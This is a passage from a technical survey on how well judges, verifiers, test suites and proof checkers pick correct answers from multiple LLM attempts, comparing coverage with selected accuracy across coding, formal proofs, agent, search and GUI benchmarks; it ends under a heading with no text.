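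### Different questions and finer scores

Changing the question that the judge answers can matter as much as changing the model. On CommonGen, where pairwise judging lowered accuracy, Sunkaraneni and colleagues also had the same model accept or reject each text separately. Using the same five texts per prompt, the model selected a correct one 80.7% of the time when it judged them separately, compared with 72.7% when it compared them in pairs. The model could avoid most of the bad choices, so the problem was the comparison procedure.

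A judge's probabilities can show a preference that its stated scores don't, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' test. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. It uses a 20-level scale and shows the judge two candidates at a time.

In one example from Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a successful and a failed attempt to speed up a database query. Kwok and colleagues ran the comparison 100 times.

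| Scoring method | Successful attempt higher | Tie | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over probabilities, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over probabilities, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The finer scores removed the ties but also introduced errors, because the preference they revealed was noisy. Accuracy on this pair rose from 56% to 77%, with a tie counted as half right. Averaging many stated scores would also have ranked the successful attempt first, since the failed one never scored higher.

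Across a larger sample of attempts, one judge call with averaged probabilities was right on 74.7% of pairs and never tied. With stated scores, one call tied on 26.7% of pairs, and reaching about the same accuracy took 16 calls. Asking the judge separately about the task requirements, the output and signs of errors also raised accuracy. Each question alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and combining them gave 78.3%.

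These are accuracies on pairs, so they don't show how much finer scoring narrows the gap. The paper also reports selected accuracy for the complete method:

| | Terminal-Bench V2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per task | 5, from one model | 3, from three models |
| Average single attempt | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Selected accuracy | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Coverage | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Recovery | 38% | 25% |

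The pools are fixed, but the table has no result for the same judge with stated scores, so it can't show what the finer scores contributed. The Terminal-Bench improvement also amounts to only three of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, always choosing Claude Opus 4.5's attempt would have scored 76.8%, so the judge improved on the best single model by 1.4 points.

A further test changed only which pairs of attempts the judge compared. With 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, a short tournament of 2,570 comparisons selected a successful attempt 65.8% of the time, and a full tournament of 13,111 comparisons did so 67.4% of the time. Making five times as many comparisons narrowed the gap by only 1.6 points, so the short tournament was not the main source of the judge's errors.

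### A judge that gathers evidence

A judge that reads only the record of an agent's work may have to trust what the agent reports. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the judge inspect files and run programs. One part of the system lists the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work. Other parts propose checks, run them and review the results. A fixed rule then ranks the candidates by how well the evidence supports them.

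The test used 445 published attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks. Sun and colleagues replayed the recorded commands to reconstruct the files each agent left behind. All five attempts had the same outcome on 53 tasks, so the choice of attempt mattered on only 36.

| Judge | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues' method, GPT-5.6 Luna, stated scores | 74 | 24 |
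| Kwok and colleagues' method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged probabilities | about 78 | about 28 |
| Evidence-gathering judge, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Tasks with at least one successful attempt | 86 | 36 |

With the same underlying model, a judge that gathered evidence missed 6 tasks, compared with 12 for the judge that read only the transcripts. This is fairly good evidence that the transcript-only judge missed successes that could have been identified. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because the evidence-gathering judge had more information, a different procedure and far more computation. It took tens of minutes per attempt, while the transcript-only judge took seconds per comparison.

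The size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide token probabilities, so the first judge ran without the finer scores its method was designed to use. A version with those scores, from a different model, was only about two tasks behind the new judge. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts succeeded, so a tie between a success and a failure counted in the judge's favor. Even a six-task difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.03) only if the new judge solved every task that the first judge did.

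Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker result partly to the first judge's closely spaced scores, 77% of which fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so close spacing does harm only if the scores vary between calls by more than they differ between candidates.

In two of the six remaining misses, the judge accepted a failed attempt because it checked it against files the agent itself had produced. In another two, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. Only the last two came from a lack of information, because the judge could not run a necessary check.

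Sun and colleagues tested whether a stronger judge would help by replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra on selected pools and keeping the procedure the same. On one task, Terra corrected both a false acceptance and a false rejection, which changed the selected attempt to a successful one. On other tasks, it repeated Luna's mistakes. Because they chose pools where Luna had made errors, these cases illustrate what a stronger judge can fix but can't show how much it would improve accuracy overall.

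A judge that gathers evidence can also find faults in the answer key. One task asked for a fast eigenvalue program, and the judge found an input on which a program that had passed the benchmark violated the stated requirement. Rejecting such a program is correct but counts against the judge.

### A stronger judge for a small generator

Landesberg compared five judge models on identical candidates and found that recovery ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%, so most of the weakest judge's gap came from the judge rather than the candidate pool.

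*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large effect when a strong judge guided a small agent. At each step of a command-line task, TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, proposed several actions, and a judge picked one for the agent to carry out.

| Judge choosing from the whole list of actions | Success with 4 actions per step | Success with 8 |
|---|---|---|
| TMAX-9B | 49.3% | 51.0% |
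| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Without a judge, TMAX-9B succeeded on 50.0% of attempts. Letting it choose among its own actions made almost no difference, while a stronger judge using the same procedure raised the success rate by as much as 18 percentage points. When TMAX-9B compared eight actions in pairs, it reached 54.8%, and training it on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised this to 57.1%.

This experiment used the same generator throughout, but the pool of candidates changed. Each chosen action changes the state of the computer, which changes the actions the model proposes next. Once the two judges make different choices, they are therefore choosing from different candidates. Individual actions also have no answer key, so there is no coverage curve to compare with.

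The result is good evidence that TMAX-9B judged its own actions poorly, but the 17-point difference between the judges does not measure any narrowing of the coverage-selection gap. This is because the judge chooses one of eight actions at each step, and an attempt can have up to 64 steps. A strong judge can steer the agent to a solution that it would rarely reach alone, even in a large pool of complete attempts.

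Kang and colleagues also compared judges on stored states, giving each judge the same candidate actions. After training, TMAX-9B's top choice matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in 57.8% of states, up from 38.5%. However, this measures agreement with another judge, not correctness. A test of the gap would need an answer key as well as a fixed pool. The two judges could, for example, choose among the same complete attempts.

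In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, the evidence-gathering judge gave an agent feedback while the agent was still working. The agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63 without the judge. The feedback helped produce new solutions, so the improvement combines better judging with better generation.

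## Tasks with a proof checker or a test suite

On some tasks, a tool such as Lean or a test suite can select among the candidates. The remaining gap depends mainly on how many wrong candidates the tool accepts, which is none for Lean but can be many for a test suite.

### Formal proofs

The system can submit the first proof that Lean accepts, so selected accuracy equals coverage at every k.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests its 32-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a US university mathematics competition, written in Lean. The model wrote each proof from scratch, and Lean checked every one.

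| Proofs sampled per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 32 | 48 |
| 64 | 59 |
| 1,024 | 88 |
| 2,048 | 93 |

All 45 PutnamBench problems first proved after the initial 32 samples count as solved, because no judge has to pick out the valid proof. In the 2024 MATH experiment, by contrast, the accuracy of the selected answers barely rose after the first 100 samples. The generator limited the PutnamBench results, since it found no valid proof for 86% of the problems.

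Stronger systems have solved many more problems. The January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists Hilbert with 462 solved, using an average of 1,840 samples per problem, and Aleph Prover with 668. By the end of September, several systems had solved all 672, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026).

Lean can also guide the generator during an attempt. In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a model edited a proof file and received Lean's error messages after every edit. It continued until a separate validator accepted the proof or the budget ran out. With GPT-5.5, one run per problem solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, and retries solved the other two.

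The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort in such a system, since one attempt can include over a thousand rounds of revision. Moalla and colleagues therefore compared costs. On five research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138. Matching or exceeding that rate with three attempts per problem cost $202, although repeated attempts reached higher success rates at larger budgets.

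#### What the zero gap depends on

The checker has to confirm that the proof is of the right theorem, because otherwise a generator could pass by proving something easier. Leang and colleagues counted a proof only if it contained the original statement word for word and had no placeholders for unfinished steps. The validator in h1 also rejects proofs that add assumptions.

The formal statement also has to express what its author meant. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 open problems from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems written in Lean. h1 settled eight of them. It also produced short disproofs of several statements that turned out to contain mistakes, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis.

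If an evaluator counts such a disproof as a success, coverage and selected accuracy rise equally and the gap stays at zero, even though the system has not settled the intended problem. More sampling makes this more likely, because a loophole is often easier to find than a real proof. Someone who understands the mathematics therefore has to check the statement, but only once, however many proofs the system samples.

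Lean can also fail to finish. All sixteen h1 attempts on another Erdős problem ended in timeouts. A valid proof that exceeds the time limit counts as a failure on both curves, so it lowers coverage without creating a gap.

### Competitive programming

Programming contests usually publish a few example tests with each problem and use a larger hidden set to decide whether a submission is correct. This makes them suitable for measuring selection, because the system can use the public tests to choose a program and the evaluator can use the hidden tests to check whether that program is correct.

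Brown and colleagues note that the performance of AlphaCode, a 2022 system from DeepMind, kept improving as it sampled up to a million programs per problem. But it could submit only a few of those programs.

Allowing a few submissions instead of one makes selection much easier. With a judge that has a 10% false acceptance rate, accuracy on the hard problem described earlier cannot exceed 32% when the system submits one program. If the system could submit ten accepted programs from a very large pool, at least one would be right 98% of the time. A result with ten submissions is therefore not comparable with selected accuracy, which allows only one.

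#### CodeContests

Iyengar measured how well public tests select programs for 140 CodeContests problems. He or she ran 80,403 distinct programs from the pools released by Brown and colleagues, first against the public tests and then against all the tests.

The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but accepted many on a few. The success rate therefore kept rising with the budget. In simulations based on the measured rates, it rose from 2.9% with a budget equivalent to four samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to 15.3% with a budget equivalent to 256. Most of the remaining failures were on problems that none of the three generators ever solved, so a better selector would not have helped with them.

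When public tests are the only selector, a system can stop at the first program that passes, since later ones are no more likely to be right. In Iyengar's simulations, this saved 5% to 25% of the budget with almost no loss of accuracy.

#### Test-Time Self-Play

In Hu's LiveCodeBench experiment, public tests selected programs much better than a language model did. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of the tests but always used the full test suite as the answer key.

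They used 28 recent LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. They compared seven filters:

- one that accepts every program;
- three made from a few tests each, chosen to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs;
- the public tests, the private tests, and both together.

Qwen3-8B wrote new inputs for some of the tests in the middle three filters. These inputs had no official outputs, so Yoshiyama and colleagues ran programs known to be correct on each input and kept the input only if all the programs gave the same output. The filters needed very few tests. The one that rejected about 75% of wrong programs averaged 1.5 tests per problem, compared with 40 in the full suite.

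Each method produced eight programs per problem, and its score was the share of programs passing the filter that were correct, which equals the expected accuracy of choosing one of those programs at random. When the filter is the full test suite, the score for independent samples equals coverage at k = 8.

The table shows how these filters should affect plain sampling, based on the accept-or-reject formula and Qwen3-8B's published success rate on each problem. The calculation assumes that the filters accept every correct program and reject exactly the stated share of wrong ones.

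| Wrong programs rejected | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 27% | 37% | 37% |
| 75% | 27% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 27% | 66% | 87% |

With a filter that rejects three quarters of wrong programs, almost all of the benefit comes from the first eight samples. Going from 8 to 64 samples raises coverage by another 21 points but barely changes selected accuracy. In the experiment, too, larger pools helped plain sampling mainly when the filter was strong.

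Yoshiyama and colleagues also tried a form of majority vote that groups programs by their outputs on the test inputs and picks from the largest group. In Qwen3-8B's samples, the largest group was correct on only 10 of the 28 problems. With a large pool and no filter, this vote can reach at most 36% accuracy, about the same as with a filter that rejects half of the wrong programs.

The paper's own method trains the model on practice problems that the model writes itself, based on the problem it has to solve. With no filter, this raised the score by 35 points. The method narrows the gap by making the generator produce correct programs more often, not by improving selection. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved at most 10% of the time, the training made almost no difference. With the strongest tests, it did slightly worse than plain sampling, which could still find a rare correct program.

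### Short functions

HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short Python programming problems with few tests per problem. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests to determine whether those programs were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families.

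In one problem, a function had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One program also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the extended ones.

Weaker models' programs were wrong more often even when they passed the original tests, so these models had lower precision ceilings. A weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however many samples it draws, if its passing programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. For this reason, several of the models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

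The effect came mostly from a subset of problems with poor tests, and better tests for those problems would raise the ceiling. In some of the disagreements, the extended tests may also have rejected reasonable programs. For example, one problem did not specify what to do with an empty list, and the extended tests failed programs that raised an error instead of returning an empty list.

#### When to stop sampling

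A wrong program that passes its tests can be worse than no program at all, because someone may put it into use. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong one a cost of c, and no program a value of 0. If an accepted program is correct with probability q, submitting it has an expected value of

$$q-c(1-q),$$

which is positive only if q is greater than c/(1+c). When a wrong program costs as much as a correct one is worth, q has to exceed 50%. When it costs four times as much, q has to exceed 80%.

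Models usually produce a passing program for an easy problem within a few samples. If many samples have produced none, the problem is probably hard, and the first program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With a penalty of four for accepting a wrong program, the best limit was at most five samples per problem for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested. This limit is chosen before seeing which problems are hard, and the calculation included no penalty for drawing samples.

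#### The replication with 17 models

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released and measured a different error rate, the tests' false acceptance rate (the share of wrong programs that pass). On HumanEval, this rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with model accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP, the correlation was 0.95 across 10 models.

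This is compatible with the earlier finding that weaker models do worse, because this paper measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, while the earlier one measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs. Of every 1,000 programs, 100 are right and about 14 wrong ones pass, so 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 900 of every 1,000 are right and 31 wrong ones pass, so only 3% of the accepted programs are wrong.

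The strong model's mistakes are harder for the tests to catch, probably because its wrong programs are nearly correct and fail only on unusual inputs. But it makes so few mistakes that its accepted programs are still more likely to be right.

Resetting the threshold removed a similar effect for reward models, but a pass-or-fail test has no threshold to reset. An evaluator who changes the generator therefore has to measure the tests' false acceptance rate again. The replication used the same programs as the original study, so it confirms the pattern in that data but adds no evidence about newer models.

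### Repairs to whole repositories

On SWE-bench, a system usually has no tests for the bug when it chooses a fix, because the benchmark hides the tests it uses for grading. A language model can choose by reading the fixes and the code, as GPT-5.4 nano did in the experiment described earlier, or a model can write its own tests.

*Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) combines these options in a system called CodeMonkeys. The system writes ten candidate fixes with accompanying tests and revises each fix after running it. It then uses the tests to vote on the candidates, and a language model helps make the final choice. Brown reports that combining voting with model selection worked better than either method alone and recovered over half of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

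If a model misreads a bug report in the same way when it writes a fix and a test, the model-written test will accept the wrong fix and may reject a correct one. In the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the human-written tests could not reject a correct program, because a program counted as correct only if it passed them. Their results may therefore understate the problems with model-written tests.

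R2E-Gym, a project that trains software agents, released many attempts at fixing SWE-bench Verified bugs, along with scores from a language model that reads each fix without running it. The threshold experiments described earlier used these attempts. Iyengar also found that the model gave higher scores to fixes for easier bugs, with a correlation of 0.59 between a bug's average score and its success rate. The chance that a correct fix scored above a wrong one was 79% across all bugs but 75% for fixes to the same bug, which is the only comparison that matters for selection.

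### When the test suite is wrong

Test suites can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same fix. Two of the problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so some fixes passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order.

Inconsistent tests can create a gap even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose every fix in a pool is correct but each has a 20% chance of failing when the tests run. With ten fixes, at least one will almost certainly pass, so coverage is close to 100%, but the fix the judge selects will pass only 80% of the time. If 11.3% of problems had tests this inconsistent, even a perfect judge would have a gap of 2.3 points, almost as large as GPT-5.4 nano's gap of 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

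Flaky tests can also inflate coverage. If each of 250 wrong fixes passes on 1% of runs, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. Brown and colleagues repeated their SWE-bench Lite analysis without the problems that had flaky tests and got similar coverage, so flaky tests did not explain their result. They did not test selection on that benchmark, and the effect on the gap could be larger.

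In CodeContests, by contrast, 35 of the 122 test problems with known correct Python solutions have tests that reject at least one of those solutions. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. Others have test inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the number must be positive, and correct programs can handle such inputs differently.

When a problem has several valid outputs but its tests accept only one, no judge could reliably avoid choosing correct programs that the tests reject, because the problem doesn't specify which output the tests accept.

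Evaluators can find many of these faults before testing a judge. Running the benchmark's own solutions several times reveals tests that are inconsistent or too narrow. When a problem allows several outputs, evaluators can use a short program to check whether an output is valid instead of comparing it with a single expected output. Problems that no system solves are also worth inspecting. Iyengar found 26 bugs, out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that none of 175 submitted systems had fixed. Some of these may be very hard, but others may have tests that require something missing from the bug report.

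### Using these tasks to test a judge

A system that can run a reliable checker has little need for a judge. The checker is still useful for testing a judge, because the evaluator can withhold it during selection and use it only to mark the candidates afterwards. The miniF2F-hard experiment described earlier used Lean this way, so marking errors can't explain its 7.3-point gap.

The candidates must not reveal the checker's verdict. h1 keeps working until its validator accepts the proof, so its failed attempts may be visibly unfinished, and a judge could score well by looking for placeholders. Complete proofs written without feedback, like those from Pythagoras-Prover, make a better pool. For the same reason, the evaluator should remove test results from software agents' records, and a judge that can run code should work in a copy of the repository without the hidden tests.

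The answer key also has to be stricter than any tests the judge can use. If Stroebl and colleagues had both selected and graded programs with the original HumanEval tests, every accepted program would have counted as correct and the gap would have been zero. The gap is also zero when a paper reports pass@k on a coding benchmark as the accuracy of a system that selects with the benchmark's own tests.

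If the system will have public tests in practice, the most useful measurement is how much the judge adds to them. Suppose a pool has 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, and the public tests accept all the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. A random choice is correct 10% of the time from the full pool and 53% of the time from the programs that pass. A judge that can recognise as wrong only the programs that fail the public tests looks useful on the full pool but adds nothing once the tests have run. The evaluator should measure the judge alone, the public tests alone, and the judge choosing among programs that pass the public tests.

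Filters of known strength, like those in *Test-Time Self-Play*, also make a judge's accuracy easier to interpret. On those 28 problems, a judge that picks a correct program from eight samples 47% of the time would be about as useful as a test that accepts every correct program and rejects three quarters of wrong ones. This comparison applies only to pools of eight, because the test gains almost nothing from more samples, while the accuracy of a judge that ranks programs could still rise or fall.

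## Tasks with no checker when the choice is made

When no program can test the candidates, a system has to choose with a judge or a vote. An evaluator with an answer key can still measure the gap by marking the candidates afterwards. Many users test a judge on a task with an answer key and then use it on a task without one. This only makes sense if a judge that does well on the first task also does well on the second.

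### Short answers in maths and science

The selector that does best on one benchmark may not do best on another. In Iyengar's comparison on MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score beat using language-model judges to accept or reject answers (86–93% against about 81%). On GPQA, it did worse than a single judge call per answer (about 43% against 46–49%). Someone who tested both selectors only on MATH-500 would choose the wrong one for GPQA. GPQA is harder, but that alone wouldn't change which selector is better.

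The size of the reversal is uncertain because Saad-Falcon and colleagues got much better results with Weaver on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of GPQA questions. Their fitted curve for that set levels off at 67%, below the 72.1% they reported but far above 43%. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that Weaver is bad at science questions.

The best number of judge calls also depends on the benchmark. With a fixed budget, always making one call lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on GPQA but only 0.1 points on MATH-500.

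Results carried over much better between questions from the same benchmark. Iyengar's planning method used 32 answers to each question in a random half of the benchmark to choose the number of judge calls for the other half. Its choices came within 0.06 points of the best available option on MATH-500 and 0.02 points on GPQA. A small labelled sample from the real task may therefore be more useful than a large test on a different task.

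A judge's error rates can vary with question difficulty, even within one benchmark. On GPQA, the rates at which the judges accepted right and wrong answers correlated with difficulty at 0.54 and 0.65, respectively. A judge's results could therefore change on science questions with a different mix of difficulty.

#### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

GPQA questions have four options, so ten random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a generator can solve the questions. The curves that Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted to GPQA Diamond give these values at 100 answers per question:

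| Generator size | Coverage | Weaver's selected accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 81% | 67% | 14 points |
| 8 billion parameters | 95% | 45% | 50 points |

The smaller model has higher coverage, probably because it spreads its answers over more of the options. A judge could not reliably pick out a lucky guess without working out the answer itself. Some of the 50-point gap therefore comes from guessing.

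### Proofs in ordinary language

Two written proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word, so a program can't take a majority vote. Lean can't check them unless someone first translates them into its formal language. A judge therefore has to choose a proof, and its choice is scored against grades from a person or model who reads the proofs.

Mistakes in those marks can create a gap. If the grader accepts a share g of wrong proofs, independently of each other, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong proofs is

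$$1-(1-g)^k.$$

With g = 2%, this is 2% for one proof, 15% for eight and 48% for 32. Measured coverage would therefore keep rising on theorems the generator never proves. Selected accuracy would rise much less, because the system submits only one proof per theorem.

If the judge and the grader are the same model, they may share mistakes, and the judge may select proofs that the grader wrongly accepts. The measured gap could then be close to zero even though many of the selected proofs are wrong.

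One remedy is to have a second grader read every proof that the first one accepts. If each grader accepts 2% of wrong proofs and their mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 32 wrong proofs falls from 48% to about 1%. Two copies of one model would probably share too many mistakes for this to work. The evaluator should also recheck some rejected proofs, since a grader that rejects valid proofs makes coverage look too low.

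The miniF2F-hard experiment avoids these grading problems by using Lean to determine which proofs are correct. But formal proofs include steps that informal proofs often leave to the reader, so a judge could do better or worse on informal ones.

### General agents

An agent's work often leaves something that a benchmark can check afterwards, such as changed files or a flight booking. In ordinary use, the agent has to choose between attempts without that check.

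*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 496 tasks from seven benchmarks, with the tools for every task available at once. Five models made up to four attempts at each task. Each model then compared its own attempts two at a time, keeping the one it judged better, until one was left. The table shows the average results for the five models.

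| | Single attempt | Choice from four | Coverage with four | Gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 16.8% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 4.8 points | 64% |
| Web search | 19.1% | 24.2% | 29.7% | 5.4 points | 49% |
| Reasoning over long documents | 38.0% | 42.7% | 58.7% | 16.0 points | 23% |
| Tool use | 52.3% | 52.2% | 66.4% | 14.2 points | −1% |

Recovery ranged from 64% to about zero, even though the models and judging procedure were the same throughout. A test on coding alone would have greatly overestimated recovery on tool use.

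The models also ranked differently on coding and search. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recovery on coding, at 82%, and the lowest on search, at 21%. Qwen3-235B had the lowest on coding, at 41%, and the highest on search, at 64%. Each model judged its own attempts, so differences between the pools of attempts may explain part of this. There were also few enough tasks for chance to matter.

One of the tool-use results looks wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.7% with one attempt but 38.3% when choosing between two, and coverage was 56.6%. If the two attempts were equally good on average, always choosing the worse one would still score about 2 × 52.7 − 56.6 = 48.8%, so bad judging alone is unlikely to explain the 38.3%. Without Gemini, average recovery on tool use is 13%, still the lowest of the four.

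#### Curves that don't measure selection

The study also plots three other "selection" curves, but they are not all comparable with coverage:

- In the self-choice test, the model judges each attempt separately, and the score is an average over attempts already known to be correct. This measures how often the model accepts correct work, and a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score.
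- The majority vote on coding tasks uses the results of the benchmark's hidden tests, which a user wouldn't have.
- GPT-5's score counts a rejected attempt as a failure even when there is only one attempt. On search tasks, DeepSeek-R1 was right 20.1% of the time with one attempt, but the score with GPT-5 as the judge was 7.0%.

Li and colleagues suggest that models judge their own work better than GPT-5 does because they are familiar with their own way of reasoning. This may be true, but these results are poor evidence for it because the models' own scores start at the accuracy of a single attempt, while GPT-5's scores already include its rejections. A fair comparison would have GPT-5 choose one attempt from the same pool.

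#### Judges that an agent writes for itself

In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had a model write instructions for its own judges using only public information, such as a company's policy and the available tools. If the judges failed the first attempt, the agent tried again with their feedback. The system submitted the second attempt only if it passed or scored clearly higher than the first.

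The tasks included customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, along with work in simulated apps. In repeated runs with GPT-5.5, always submitting the better attempt would have raised success by 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the domain. These gaps are small partly because the agent made a second attempt on only 20% to 39% of tasks. The second attempt also used feedback from the first, so this was not ordinary repeated sampling.

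In single runs, how well judges separated successful attempts from failed ones depended on the combination of model and domain, not on the domain alone. On telecom tasks, GPT-5.5's judges scored successful attempts 0.29 higher than failed ones on average, the best result among its five domains. Claude Opus 4.8's judges scored successful telecom attempts 0.01 lower than failed ones, the worst result among its four domains, and the gap between coverage and judge-selected accuracy was 18.4 points.

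### Search agents

Search agents leave a record of the documents behind each answer, and a selector can compare these records across attempts. TRACE, the small network that Zhou and colleagues trained to choose between search runs, does this in four steps:

1. It splits each run into its searches, the passages it found and its final answer.
2. It links runs that found the same passage or opened the same document.
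3. It passes information along these links, so that evidence in one run can affect the score of another.
4. It scores each answer using the evidence from its own run and returns the highest-scoring one.

It also uses the number of runs that gave each answer, so it can learn to follow the majority when that works.

The table gives average results for two agents on three sets of difficult search questions. A single run was right 59.7% of the time.

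| k | Coverage | Majority vote | TRACE | TRACE's gap | Recovery from single run | Recovery from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.2% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 4.4 points | 65% | 34% |
| 4 | 80.1% | 69.7% | 71.5% | 8.6 points | 58% | 17% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 10.8 points | 59% | 12% |
| 16 | 90.9% | 75.5% | 78.6% | 12.3 points | 61% | 20% |

TRACE's gap almost tripled between two runs and sixteen, but its recovery from a single run stayed near 60%.

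However, measuring recovery from a single run gives TRACE too much credit. Majority vote gained 5.8 points with two runs, even though a vote between two different answers is a tie. Most of this gain probably came from dropping runs that ended without an answer, which made up 28% of gpt-oss-120b's runs on BrowseComp-Plus, one of the three sets. Majority vote is the better baseline here because it drops the same runs as TRACE.

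A language model, Qwen3-32B, decided which answers were correct, which adds some uncertainty. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers, coverage at k = 16 would be less than two points too high, so its errors would explain only a small part of the 12.3-point gap.

Without the links between runs, the selector's accuracy at k = 16 fell from 78.6% to 72.7%, which is below majority vote. A judge that reads each run separately may therefore seem weak when it only lacks evidence from the other runs.

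#### Moving the selector to new agents

Zhou and colleagues trained one version of TRACE for simple question answering and another for longer web research. Each version worked with several agents without further training. The question-answering version was trained on runs by Qwen2.5-14B and beat majority vote on pools from all six generators tested, including three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. This is good evidence that a selector can work with new agents on similar tasks. They didn't test whether the question-answering version also works for web research.

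The gap still depended on the agent. The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, with 16 runs per question.

| | Coverage | Majority vote | TRACE | TRACE's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.6% | 38.1% | 41.2% | 17.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.1% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 6.3 points |

TRACE beat majority vote by 3.1 points with the base model but by only 0.7 points after reinforcement learning, even though the gap between coverage and TRACE's accuracy was much smaller after training. The trained agent tended to find the same passages in every run, so TRACE had less new evidence to compare and fewer correct answers to miss.

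### Clicking on a screen

Agents that operate a computer have to turn an instruction such as "open the settings" into a position on the screen to click. A click is correct if it lands inside the right button or icon. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models make eight attempts at each of 2,500 such tasks.

Exact positions rarely match, so an ordinary majority vote doesn't work. Liu and colleagues instead chose the click with the smallest total distance to the others:

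$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p_i}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert.$$

This usually picks a click from the largest cluster. If six clicks land on the wrong button and two on the right one, it picks the wrong button.

An oracle selector, which picks a correct click whenever one of the eight sampled clicks is right, would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single click made without random sampling. Choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the single click was wrong but at least one of the eight was right, often only one or two were right, so the correct clicks were rarely in the largest cluster.

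This is good evidence that agreement between clicks is a poor way to choose, but Liu and colleagues didn't test a judge. A judge could look at the screenshot and check what is under each click. This might work even for a lucky click, because the judge only has to recognise the button.

The possible benefit of choosing among attempts also varied between models. The eight attempts included both right and wrong clicks on 32.6% of tasks for Qwen3.5-4B but only 9.2% for MAI-UI-8B, a model trained for this kind of work. An evaluator would need to run MAI-UI-8B on over three times as many tasks to get the same number of mixed pools.

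### Open-ended writing and chat

An essay or a chat reply may have no correct answer to compare it with. In tests such as Landesberg's on Chatbot Arena prompts, the gap measures disagreement between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings, so it can't show which ratings are better.

An evaluator can still learn something about the judge by testing it on a related task, asking experts to check some of the replies, or both.

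#### Testing on a related task

The related task should have an answer key and resemble the real one as closely as possible. Search questions with known answers could test a judge for research reports, and simulated bookings could test one for customer service. The generator, answer length and number of candidates should also match the intended use.

Such a test can show whether the judge detects factual mistakes or broken rules, but not whether it recognises clear writing or a suitable tone. A judge could therefore do well on it and still choose dull or confusing replies.

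The general-agent results suggest how uncertain the transfer can be. Recovery was 64%, 49%, 23% and −1% in the four domains. If we treat these as a random sample of domains, a standard 95% prediction interval for a fifth domain runs from below −60% to above 100%, so we can rule out almost no value. A closely related task should give a better prediction, but the evaluator has to argue that the tasks are similar.

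#### Asking experts to check some of the replies

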